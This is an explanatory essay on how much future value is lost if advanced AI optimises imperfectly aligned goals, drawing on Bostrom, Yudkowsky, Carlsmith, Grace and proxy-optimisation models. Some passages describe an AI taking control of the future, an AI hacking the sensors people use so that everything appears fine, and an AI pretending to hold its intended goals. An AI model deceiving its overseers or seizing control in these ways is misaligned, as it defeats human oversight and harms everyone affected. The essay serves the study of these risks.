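# How much long-run value is lost when advanced AI pursues imperfectly aligned goals

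## The scale on which lost value is measured

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human intentions or values. Much of the work on it concerns how likely developers are to fail and how they could avoid failing. How much value a failure would lose is a separate question. Suppose that very capable AI systems come to steer civilisation for thousands or millions of years, with goals that are partly good, nearly right, or right but mixed with something else. The resulting future might be worth almost as much as one under perfectly aligned AI, a tiny fraction of that, or less than an empty universe. People who argue about which it is disagree about ethics and about how AI works, but they often also measure from different baselines, so it helps to settle the units first.

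### Alignment, proxies and optimisation

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that calling a system aligned means little until one has said for whom, to what degree and by what standard. Under one demanding definition, an AI is fully aligned if its goals match what the people it serves would want after careful reflection. Imperfectly aligned goals overlap with human values but omit, misweigh, distort or dilute some part of them. An AI with such goals need not be hostile to anyone and might do much of what people hoped for.

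Imperfect alignment is hard to avoid because nobody knows how to write human values down in full. Developers instead use a proxy, a measure or goal that stands in for what people value. Many current AI systems, for instance, learn from human feedback. People rank a system's responses, and training turns the rankings into a partial encoding of what people want. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea with two functions, where f gives the value that humans assign to each possible state of the world and g gives the value that the AI assigns. Developers cannot guarantee that g equals f, only that g passes some test of similarity to f. Any g that passes counts as a proxy for f.

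In the same paper, optimisation means moving probability towards the states that score highest on g. One rule multiplies the starting probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)), where k is optimising power, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. With two equally likely starting states that score 0.5 and 1 on g, the probability of the higher-scoring state stays at 50% when k = 0, rises to about 62% when k = 1, and exceeds 99% when k = 10.

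That rule does not include the human function f. A weak optimiser leaves the world much as it was, so a mistake in g does limited harm. A powerful one brings about the state that scores highest on g, and people get whatever value f has in that state. This reasoning underlies value fragility, the claim that a future strongly optimised for slightly wrong values will be worth little by the right ones.

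### Five ways for goals to be slightly wrong

An AI's goals can be imperfect in several different ways, and there is no reason to expect each to lose the same amount of value. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) lists ways in which a rich and peaceful future society could still go badly wrong morally. Its examples concern future decision-makers in general, but most apply directly to an AI with the same error in its goals.

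- A missing value. An AI promotes wellbeing and gives no weight to variety, so it fills the future with near-identical lives, each tuned to be as happy as possible. If diversity matters morally, such a future could lose almost all its value.
- Wrong weights between values. An AI cares about both autonomy and suffering, but it gives suffering too little weight and lets some of it persist for autonomy's sake. Training can produce errors of this sort, because human choices mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a constructed example in which even a slight confusion of the two leads to severe misalignment.
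- A concept that fails in unfamiliar cases. Philosophers variously identify wellbeing with good experiences, with getting what one wants, or with a list of goods that includes knowledge and friendship. Today the three accounts recommend much the same things. A civilisation that can design new kinds of minds could build "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss with no autonomy or growth, and there the accounts come apart completely.
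- A small weight on human values among other goals. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a superintelligent AI that takes control, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps *Homo sapiens* around "as we have done with giant pandas".
- Good goals held by only some AI systems. Forethought also considers a future in which groups with different values divide up space, roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. Put AI systems in the place of those groups. If the ones with good goals control a third of all resources and the rest produce nothing of worth, the future might achieve about a third of what was possible.

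A concept that fails only in unfamiliar cases is perhaps the hardest failure to notice in advance. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares the problem to drawing curves through a finite set of points, where many curves fit every point but differ wildly elsewhere. Checking an AI's idea of wellbeing against familiar cases doesn't test how it applies to unfamiliar ones.

When an AI gives human values only a small weight, or when only some AI systems have good goals, human values get a limited share of the resources, even if the AI understands them perfectly. The loss then depends on how much good that share can do. Human survival is therefore a poor guide to the value of the future. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an AI takeover that left everyone alive would still probably make the future much less good, because the AI systems would decide what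 happens to the resources of space.

### How many lives are at stake

The standard estimate of those resources comes from *Astronomical Waste* (2003), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated what humanity loses for each century that it delays settling space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, holds about 10¹³ stars. He also assumed that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ human minds at once, or roughly 10³⁸ lives per century. Bostrom puts the loss at about 10²⁹ potential lives for every second of delay.

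Bostrom also gave a more cautious figure for readers who doubt that simulated people are possible. If an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and each second of delay would forgo more than 10¹³ lives, about 10¹⁵ times fewer than in the digital estimate. Both estimates count only one supercluster, which Bostrom notes is a small part of what civilisation could reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies humanity could affect at 20 billion.

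These numbers depend on several assumptions. The digital figure assumes that consciousness depends on how the parts of a brain work together, whatever they are made of, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* explains. To convert the number of lives into an amount of value, Bostrom assumes that one person's welfare counts no less because many others are also happy, and that a good life counts the same whenever someone lives it. He thinks both of these assumptions can be relaxed somewhat without changing the conclusion, as long as a significant part of what is good adds up in this way.

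Bostrom also assumes that the lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, since a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could surely provide decent conditions. That seems reasonable if humans direct the future, but it is much of what is in dispute if imperfectly aligned AI does. The AI could support 10³⁸ good lives per century but might use that capacity for something else, so Bostrom's figures are best read as a measure of capacity.

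### A scale from 0 to 1

Counts of lives are awkward to reason with and don't measure the quality of a future. Dividing outcomes into survival and catastrophe is too coarse. Forethought points out that extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe, which is the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A stable global tyranny, for example, could cause one without extinction. Imperfectly aligned AI could lead almost anywhere between disaster and the best possible future, so the measure needs to include intermediate values.

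Moorhouse and MacAskill build one out of gambles. They fix two points. Near-term extinction scores 0. The best feasible future, which humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, scores 1, and they place it at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged by someone far better informed than anyone is now. Any other future F gets its score from a comparison with a bet on those two outcomes:

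v(F) = p, if F for certain is exactly as good as a chance p of the best feasible future and a chance 1 − p of extinction.

A future scores 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a bet with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. Someone who thinks the future is better than that bet must score it above 0.3. The score is also the fraction of the best feasible future's value that it achieves.

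Futures worse than extinction have negative values, which can be assigned in the same way. Suppose F is such a future, and extinction is exactly as good as a gamble with probability q of the best feasible future and probability 1 − q of F. Then q + (1 − q)·v(F) = 0, so v(F) = −q/(1 − q). If a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and F is exactly as good as extinction, F has a value of −1. If it takes a 90% chance of the best feasible future to offset a 10% chance of F, the value is −9. The scale has an upper limit of about 1 but no corresponding lower limit.

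Zero on the scale represents human extinction, which Moorhouse and MacAskill define as the human population falling to nothing with no morally valuable successor in its place. A future in which an AI killed everyone and went on to create worthwhile lives would therefore not automatically score 0. It would be scored on its value, like any other future.

A future above 0.9 is called near-best (Moorhouse and MacAskill also say "eutopia"), and one above 0.5 is called mostly great. Crossing either threshold adds no extra value. The scale is defined so that going from 0.45 to 0.55 is worth as much as going from 0.10 to 0.20.

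A low score can sound worse than it is, because a world that scores 0.05 may be terrible, or marvellous but small by cosmic standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free, with war gone and nature restored. Most people would probably refuse to swap it for a 60% chance of something better and a 40% chance of extinction, which commits them to scoring it above 0.6. On a linear view, where twice the resources used equally well produce twice the value, it scores close to 0 because it leaves almost all of space unused. On a bounded view, where value approaches a ceiling, it can score near the top.

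### Moral views that resist the numbers

The gamble definition works only for moral views that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The view must rank any two prospects as better, worse or equally good (completeness). If A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C (transitivity). For any future whose value lies between extinction and the best feasible future, some probability must make a gamble between those two exactly as good as that future (continuity). Mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison must not reverse it (independence).

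Many reasonable people hold views that violate one of these assumptions. Someone may think that neither a future of religious contemplation nor a future of scientific discovery is better, and that the two are not equal either, which violates completeness. MacAskill concedes that completeness is a very substantive assumption, though he cites work by the philosopher Erik Carlson showing that some incomplete views still permit this kind of measurement. Someone else may hold that no bet involving any chance of extinction could be as good as a decent future. That violates continuity, and the scale then cannot be used to distinguish one decent future from another, since each is better than every bet with p below 1. A more radical view denies that outcomes can be good or bad impartially, rather than good or bad for someone, which leaves nothing for the scale to measure.

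The scale is compatible with some views that might seem to conflict with it. A person can believe that the 30–70 bet is exactly as good as some future and also that imposing such a bet on other people would be very wrong. For this reason, MacAskill separates hoping for a gamble from choosing it, which leaves room for ethical theories that are not only about outcomes. The scale also does not depend on objective moral truth, since people who doubt that such truth exists can read "better" as "what I would prefer after ideal reflection".

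Person-affecting views, on which morality concerns people who exist or will exist anyway, are a harder case. Bostrom considers a version on which the loss of potential lives does not count. Extinction is then bad mainly because it shortens the lives of people now living, by an average of perhaps 40 years each. Someone who holds this view can still assign numbers to futures, but the distance between 0 and 1 now depends on how much people alive today stand to gain, rather than on 10³⁸ unborn lives. That gain could itself be enormous if some people alive today live long enough to use the resources of space.

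### The choice of baseline

A future worth 0.05 falls 0.95 short of the best feasible one. Not all of that loss can be attributed to misaligned AI, because people in full control of well-aligned AI might also fall far short. They could settle on mistaken values, or care little about doing what is best. MacAskill holds roughly that humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving and that, if it does, the future would be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. At exactly 80% and 10%, removing every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the expected score, while perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much. His calculation counts takeover by misaligned AI as a failure to survive and therefore assumes a value of roughly zero for it, but a study of imperfect goals has to examine that value.

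The cost of misalignment is the difference between the flawed AI's future and the future that people would have reached with aligned AI. Say the human-run future is worth 0.20 and the flawed AI's future 0.05. Misalignment then costs 0.15 of the potential, but it costs 75% of what was in reach. Holding the flawed future at 0.05 and changing only the human-run one gives very different answers:

| Human-run future with aligned AI | Flawed AI's future | Shortfall from best feasible | Loss from misalignment | Share of what was in reach |
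|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 94% |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 75% |
| 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 17% |

Two people can agree about what a flawed AI would do and still disagree about how much value its flaws would destroy, because one of them is more hopeful about humanity. Pessimism about human-run futures also limits the possible loss. If MacAskill's 0.10 were right for those futures, misalignment could destroy at most 0.10 of the potential value, unless it made the future's value negative.

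For decisions, the absolute difference is the figure to use. In the middle row, preventing misalignment for certain gains 0.15, and doubling the value of the human-run future from 0.20 to 0.40 gains 0.20. Forethought has a formula that keeps such gains apart. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with subscript b for doing nothing and x for taking some action. Counting catastrophe as zero, the action changes expected value by

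(P_x − P_b)·K_b + P_x·(K_x − K_b).

The left-hand term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the right-hand term is the gain from making the surviving futures better. Forethought's example is a world government that cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to 0 but makes civilisation permanently 5% less valuable. With K_b set to 1, the terms are +0.01 and −0.05, so the policy causes a net loss of 0.04.

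A human-run future might also be undemocratic. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), which Davidson labels a rough research note, compares an AI that seizes power with a person who uses AI to do the same. He leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad. He expects that an AI trained partly to be helpful and harmless might waste large parts of the future but still create a lot of value by human standards, whereas people willing to seize the world tend to be unusually self-obsessed and sometimes vengeful. If the human usurper's future were worth 0.03 and the flawed AI's 0.05, the AI takeover would be better by 0.02, but it would still lose three-quarters of the value of a better-run human future worth 0.20.

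## Why a small error in an AI's goals might cost nearly everything

The 0.05 assigned to a flawed AI's future in these comparisons was only an illustration. The best-known argument for a figure close to zero is in *Value is Fragile* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail.

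### One missing value

Yudkowsky would welcome a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures and projects nobody alive today could understand, and he thinks success would look something like this. He expects failure to look dull. To show why, he imagines minds that have almost all of human value but lack one part of it.

Yudkowsky describes three minds that each lack one part of human values. The first lacks boredom, so it finds a single excellent experience and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time. The second knows which feelings people most enjoy, but not that those feelings should be about something real, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. The third values everything people value except experience itself, so it makes real discoveries with no one there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this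 last mind is possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that more than one human value, though not every one, is such that omitting it from an AI's goals would leave a future worth roughly nothing. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he says that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would destroy most of the future's expected value. He adds that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few qualities, so he treats a good deal of human psychology as optional.

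Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not reject endless repetition as pointless if the repetition served its own goals. His standard example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that always takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips. It could fully understand that humans find paperclips dull, but this would give it no reason to make fewer.

Yudkowsky argues that an agent can be intelligent without anything like human boredom. Some people object that an agent needs it because one that never tries anything new gets stuck. He accepts that exploration is useful up to a point, but says an efficient agent explores only until further search is no longer worthwhile, then repeats the best option it has found. He considers the human desire for constant novelty for its own sake a quirk of evolution, and sees no reason for most possible minds to share it. In his view, valuable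 things appear because some agent values them and acts to create them, so if no agent in charge of the future values variety, none will work to produce it.

Yudkowsky presents this as the conclusion of a long series of essays and says he isn't giving the full defence. Anyone who shares his reactions to the examples should agree that removing an entire component of value can be ruinous, but the examples don't show what happens when every component is present and one is slightly off.

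He has also made that stronger claim, which needs its own argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism* quotes him as saying that if one takes an exact 1000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and begins to mutate it, the value created by an AI following the mutated version falls off rapidly.

### How goals come apart at the extremes

Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing Carlsmith has found to a formal argument. It is a variant of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it.

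An ordinary noisy measure isn't enough to produce disaster. Suppose that an option's score M is its true value G plus a random error e:

M = G + e.

If the true value G and the error e are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same spread, then an option that scores m has an expected true value of m/2. An option scoring 10 has an expected true value of 5, and one scoring 20 has an expected true value of 10. Choosing options with higher scores therefore still helps, even though the results fall short of those scores on average.

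In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between a measure and the value it stands for changes outside the familiar range. Among fruits, sweetness is a decent guide to ripeness and nourishment. But a food chemist can make something that is sweeter than any fruit and has no nourishment. Someone who learned to value sweetness by eating fruit would choose badly among the chemist's products.

Applied to an AI, the reasoning runs as follows.

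1. Developers train and check the AI's goal on a limited range of cases. In that range it ranks outcomes almost exactly as the human goal does.
2. The agreement depends partly on how the world happens to be. People who feel that they have made a discovery have often made one, so a goal that rewards the feeling and a goal that rewards the discovery usually recommend the same things.
3. A powerful AI chooses from a much wider range, which includes arrangements of matter that nobody has ever made. Some of them contain the feeling without the discovery.
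4. The AI brings about whatever scores highest on its own goal. If the feeling is cheaper to produce without the discovery, it produces the feeling alone.

In the worst case Carlsmith describes, the two goals are no longer correlated at all in the wider range. Knowing that a state is the best possible one by the AI's goal is then no evidence of how good it is by people's, so they should expect it to be worth as much as a state picked at random. A random arrangement of matter and energy contains nobody and nothing of interest, which puts its value at about 0 on the scale from 0 to 1.

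If this is right, the size of the original error hardly matters. Pursuing a goal that matches human judgement in 99% of ordinary cases would lead to an outcome worth the same as a random state, and so would pursuing one that matches it in 80%. But the size of the loss also depends on the values of whoever is judging. Someone whose ethics is mainly about preventing suffering has little objection to a lifeless universe of paperclips or rocks, so the same reasoning doesn't imply a great loss by their standards.

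The argument's weak point is its assumption that the correlation vanishes, when it might only weaken. Sweetness can separate completely from nourishment because a chemist can supply sweetness alone. But an AI that cared about real friendship, real knowledge and variety, and gave slightly too much weight to comfort, could get what it wanted only by producing a lot of what people want. Carlsmith says that defenders of fragility need to explain much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. Without that explanation, extremal Goodhart shows how nearly everything could be lost, but not how often that would happen.

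### What the AI has to be like

Carlsmith defines value fragility as the claim that if two agents, human or artificial, would endorse slightly different values after enough information and thought, then by default a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will be worth little by the other's. He also gives a version that compares any two slightly different value systems, whether or not the agents would endorse them on reflection. An AI might fill the universe with paperclips when it would have preferred staples had it thought longer, and that mistake would leave people no better off.

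The claim isn't true of every pair of goals, and for some pairs it holds in only one direction. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist would be fully satisfied by a paperclip maximiser's ideal future, but the maximiser would get almost nothing it values from an agent that stopped after making one. An AI that cares somewhat about how things go by human standards may also avoid the problem, if it devotes enough resources to that concern.

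Predicting anything about real AI systems requires adding claims about how they work. The most obvious is that they will optimise intensely. People often think this follows from intelligence, because any preference will lead a sufficiently powerful agent to push the world to an extreme. Carlsmith isn't sure, because whether an agent that wants something pursues it without limit may depend on more than how powerful the agent is.

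The AI's goals must also be something an agent can maximise, which requires a consistent ranking of outcomes. If a set of values contradicts itself, it is unclear what optimising it very hard would mean. Many theorists expect advanced AI systems to remove their inconsistencies, since an inconsistent agent can work against itself. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that this is guaranteed. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices that it has been inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences still run in a circle. Grace suspects that most corrections would go better. An AI may also follow rules about its own conduct, such as never coercing anyone, which don't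 translate easily into a ranking of outcomes.

The loss also depends on how many resources the AI wants. A paperclip maximiser always wants more matter, and it cares about paperclips in a billion years as much as paperclips tomorrow. Another AI might get 99% of what it wants from a tiny quantity of resources and need the galaxies only for the last 1%, which would weaken its reasons to take everything. But Carlsmith notes that if an AI has several goals and even one is insatiable, that goal will eventually account for most of the resources it uses. When an AI wants few resources, people benefit only if they can use the rest. On a linear view, an AI that was content with one solar system but kept everyone else out of the others would still waste nearly everything.

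The paperclip maximiser meets all of these conditions by definition, and Carlsmith worries that using it so often as the example makes fragility look more plausible than it is. Paperclips have almost nothing in common with what humans value, so pursuing one produces little of the other, even without strong optimisation. The example is therefore a poor test of what happens when goals differ slightly.

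Carlsmith suggests thinking instead about an AI that tries to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", three qualities that developers train for, but slightly misunderstands the words. It might count a tactful omission as honest a little more often than people would. It would usually behave much like an AI with the correct ideas. Carlsmith thinks it is far from clear how hard it would have to optimise, and in what situations, before the two diverged radically.

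Some closely related ethical theories also agree until the options become extreme. Average utilitarians want to maximize wellbeing per person, and total utilitarians want to maximize the sum. Both favor curing diseases. But an agent that controlled whole galaxies could create either a small, ecstatic population or an enormous, moderately happy one. Average utilitarians would prefer the first, and total utilitarians the second.

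A universe full of the digits of pi or static on a screen would be worthless to most people, even though neither settles into a repeating pattern. The paperclip image is therefore also misleading in suggesting that the problem is monotony. Having many complicated goals doesn't help much either, unless people share some of them and the AI devotes substantial resources to the shared ones.

Carlsmith doesn't think the examples and the abstract argument, as they stand, are enough to tell when value is fragile. When he tries to picture the futures that various other humans would consider ideal after reflection, he says he wouldn't be surprised to find them pretty great.

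### Other people's ideal futures

Nothing in extremal Goodhart restricts it to machines. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks what happens if one applies it to people.

Carlsmith starts with Yudkowsky's own examples, repeating the best experience forever and living blissfully in an experience machine. Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with either, so a future that Yudkowsky would score near 0 might score near 1 by their standards. If they would still hold these views after reflection, they are not so different from paperclip maximisers in Yudkowsky's terms.

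Carlsmith also cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who points out that rival moral systems agree about everyday life because people built them to fit the same everyday judgements. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity and disapprove of robbing the poor. But in Alexander's caricature of the two systems taken to the limit, utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious believers would have everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Carlsmith's own example compares classical utilitarians, who count both happiness and suffering, with negative utilitarians, who give priority to reducing suffering. These groups are much more alike, with similar ways of thinking and the same favorite blogs, but the classical utilitarians' ideal is a universe full of bliss and the negative utilitarians' ideal is an empty one. Even classical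 utilitarians might disagree about the exact recipe for optimal pleasure, and each faction might consider the others' recipes nearly worthless.

If every difference in values matters, the argument applies to a person's own future self as well as to other people. Reading a book or falling in love changes a person's values a little, so nobody could trust even their future self with the universe. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, but he uses it to show that anyone who accepts the argument has to say where it stops applying.

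That refutes the argument if you are confident that another decent person's ideal future would be fairly good by your standards, since the argument as stated sets no limit on which differences are fatal. You would then have to drop or amend one of its assumptions, and most of the possible changes would also weaken the case for expecting a large loss from AI. Slight differences may leave most of the correlation intact, in which case an AI whose values were as close to yours as your neighbour's are would not greatly endanger the value of the future. Or perhaps nobody will optimise hard enough for the differences to matter, which could be true of AI systems too.

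The best way to distinguish humans from AI here is to assume that humans converge on similar values when they reflect and AI systems do not. Humans do share genes, brain structure and much of their upbringing, but Carlsmith calls convergence a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also notes that a common explanation of AI misalignment applies to people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects early AI minds to be a tangle of clumsy parts whose eventual goals depend on exactly how they resolve their internal conflicts, which fairly describes human minds too.

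You could instead accept the conclusion that most other people's ideal futures would be nearly worthless to you. AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values* quotes Carlsmith's passage on diverging moral views and, as its title indicates, treats differences among humans as a reason to worry about AI. But this also lowers the baseline, because a flawed AI can't destroy much value if a future run on other people's values would have had little to begin with. MacAskill's pessimism about human-run futures is a milder version of this position. To claim that errors in an AI's goals in particular would destroy nearly all of the future's value, you would have to argue that differences among humans are mostly harmless and explain why an AI's errors are not.

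Nobody has ever had to live in another person's ideal universe. Bob may want good things mainly for himself, and Sally for herself, but neither can take everything. Carlsmith concludes that much of what looks like a problem about values is a problem about the balance of power. A reader of his essay argued similarly that if adding powerful agents with different values were always bad for us, population growth would be bad for us too. Yet it isn't obvious, the reader noted, that anyone would be better off on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion. This is a good objection to the idea that anyone with different values is a threat, but it doesn't apply to a future in which one agent controls everything, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind. Having several AI systems share control wouldn't by itself prevent the loss either, if none of them cared about anything people value.

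### Learned faces and hacked sensors

Grace argues that if humans would still disagree somewhat after unlimited reflection, then "human values" are a region rather than a point. Even one person might end up in different places within it, depending on accidents of how the reflection went. An AI whose goals fell inside the region would be no worse, in expectation, than a future run on the values of humans other than you. She grants that this could still be a huge loss if you had expected a share of the future for yourself and your own ideal is vastly better than other people's. But some differences in goals may be no worse than those between humans, so it isn't enough to show that alignment is imperfect. One has to show that the distance between the AI's goals and human goals, which she calls d, is too large, and nobody knows where that threshold lies.

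Grace expects d to be small if training works roughly as intended. People also learn values partly from examples, so the gap that training leaves may be about as large as the gaps between people, and more data should shrink it. She makes an exception for the case where training accidentally produces an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goals. Its real goals could be almost anything, so reasoning about near misses wouldn't apply.

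She then turns to Yudkowsky's examples, which she thinks show that value can't survive having one of its components set to zero. She finds it odd to call this fragility, and thinks it implies little about smaller changes. By the same reasoning, faces are fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. Yet image generators hardly ever leave out the nose. Of the artificial faces she had looked at, she remembers one made of neon green goo and almost none with blatantly unusual features. Omissions like a missing nose happen when someone works from memory, as when a child draws a face or a person writes down human values and forgets boredom. She suspects that the plan in 2009 was closer to writing values down, and that people kept the conclusion after the methods changed. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel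 makes a similar suggestion. Machine-learning systems can recognise faces and fly helicopters, though nobody can specify those skills precisely, so perhaps they can also learn human preferences.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that some small errors are harmless. Suppose the AI's valuation of every possible state is within ε of the true value. The AI may overrate the state it chooses by at most ε and underrate the best state by at most ε, so its choice is at most 2ε worse than the best state. With ε = 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, however strongly the AI optimises, it loses at most 0.02.

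They expect training to leave a different kind of error, in which the goal is nearly perfect in most situations and completely wrong in a few. Their main example is an AI that hacks all the sensors people use to check on the world, so that everything appears fine when it isn't. An AI that learned its goal from human ratings could rate this outcome very highly, because the human raters would be fooled. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help. Having the AI understand what people really want wouldn't help either, unless developers also found a way to make it act on that understanding.

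The sensor example answers Grace, who says she can't describe a slight difference in goals that would be catastrophic. The sensor error is tiny when averaged over ordinary cases, but a powerful optimiser would seek out the cases where it is large. The example also offers one way to tell differences in human values apart from errors in an AI's goals. Jenner and Treutlein point out that people with quite different values would presumably all object to the hacked sensors if they knew about them. That is plausible for deception, but it doesn't help with Carlsmith's utilitarians, who would disagree about the ideal universe even if they knew all the facts.

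Jenner and Treutlein also think that the comparison with faces doesn't hold. An image generator produces new images similar to the many examples it was trained on. Doing better than any of those examples requires more than imitation, and the obvious method is to search for the image that a face detector scores highest. With the image systems of the time, that search produced images that didn't look like faces.

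Defenders of Grace's comparison reply that nobody generates faces this way. A generator asked for its most typical face produces an ordinary one, and an AI might plan similarly, proposing actions that resemble good examples and avoiding the extremes of any score. Such an AI would be less likely to exploit errors in its goals. But it would sacrifice quality to stay close to what is familiar, and most of the value at stake lies in futures unlike anything in its examples.

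## Goals that leave out or misweigh what people care about

Yudkowsky's examples remove one component of human values entirely, and Grace objected that this reveals little about smaller errors. Some mathematical models include both kinds of error. In these models, value depends on several attributes of the world, such as happiness, variety and freedom, which compete for resources. An AI divides the resources according to its own goal, and one can calculate how much value is lost if that goal omits an attribute or gives it the wrong weight.

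### When the goal leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proposed a model with four parts.

1. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. Every attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.
2. Human utility U depends on all L attributes and rises with each of them.
3. Resources are limited. A cost function C also rises with each attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. Once the resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another.
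4. People give the AI a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The AI changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can go, and the model makes no further assumption about its route.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of these four attributes. The squares of the attributes' values can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Ad revenue is easy to measure but community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use a proxy made up of only ad revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises this proxy, utility rises at first, levels off, and then drops below its starting level. The same happens when the proxy is made up of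 any other pair of attributes.

To see why, suppose that ad revenue and engagement quality start at 1, that diversity and well-being start at 7, and that nothing can go below 0. The squares already add up to 100, and utility is 16. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of resources, while lowering one from 7 to 6 frees 13, so the system's first trades raise utility. If it takes equally from diversity and well-being, all four attributes eventually reach 5, and utility reaches its maximum of 20. But the proxy is only 10 at that point and can still rise, so the system continues until ad revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0. Utility is then about 14.1, which is 71% of the maximum and lower than the initial 16.

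Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds generally. Whenever an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the AI can reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes. So if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, no matter how much people care about it or how few resources it takes. An AI that maximized happiness and gave no weight to variety would give up all variety for slightly more happiness.

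Some omissions are harmless, though. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in which two attributes, x and y, share 5 units of resources. True value is x + 2y, and the proxy contains only y. If neither attribute can go below zero, the AI spends everything on y and reaches a value of 10. This is the maximum, because each unit creates twice as much value when spent on y as on x. *When Goodharting is optimal*, a forum post on linear and diminishing returns, argues that putting everything into one goal can be the right policy, and that people fear it because they know something about their values that they have not managed to write into the goal.

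### How large the loss can get

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* shows that, under two conditions, an AI that optimises an incomplete proxy will eventually bring utility down to or below any given level, however low.

- Take all the states that the resources allow and that reach some given level of utility, ignoring the floors. For every such level, these states must form a compact set, which loosely means that anyone who moves far enough in any direction reaches states that are either impossible or worse than the given level.
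- At least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the compactness condition holds if, among other things, the utility that people gain from each attribute per extra unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Such diminishing returns are a natural assumption for many things people value, so most of the uncertainty is about the floors.

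One of Neth's examples can show how much the floor matters. True value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. In the best state, x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If y cannot go below 0, the AI ends with x at 4.25 and a total of 4.25, or 64% of the best. If y can fall to −10, the total is −5.7, and if it can fall to −100, the total is −95.7. However far the AI lowers y, x can never exceed 4.32, so lowering y from 0 to −100 adds only 0.07 to x.

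The loss is therefore unlimited only in the sense that lowering the minimum level an attribute can reach always allows a bigger loss. Applying this to the long-run future requires a view about how low each attribute can fall. Variety and knowledge presumably can't fall below zero, so people can lose at most whatever those attributes contributed. Freedom from suffering is different, because an AI that was indifferent to suffering could permit a great deal of it.

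Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. First, it doesn't guarantee harm, because the AI may leave things no worse than they started if the floor is high enough. In the example with a floor of 0, the AI raises total value from 4 to 4.25 if x and y both start at 2, but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 if they both start at 3. Second, compactness excludes every utility function that has a lower limit, yet proxies can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

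Neth suggests two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if, in every state where true value is at its highest, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. The AI will then miss the best outcome. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. The AI will then eventually leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. His example is an academic department that maximises its number of publications. It might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in return for more of them, but no number of completely insignificant papers would make up for losing the research it does now.

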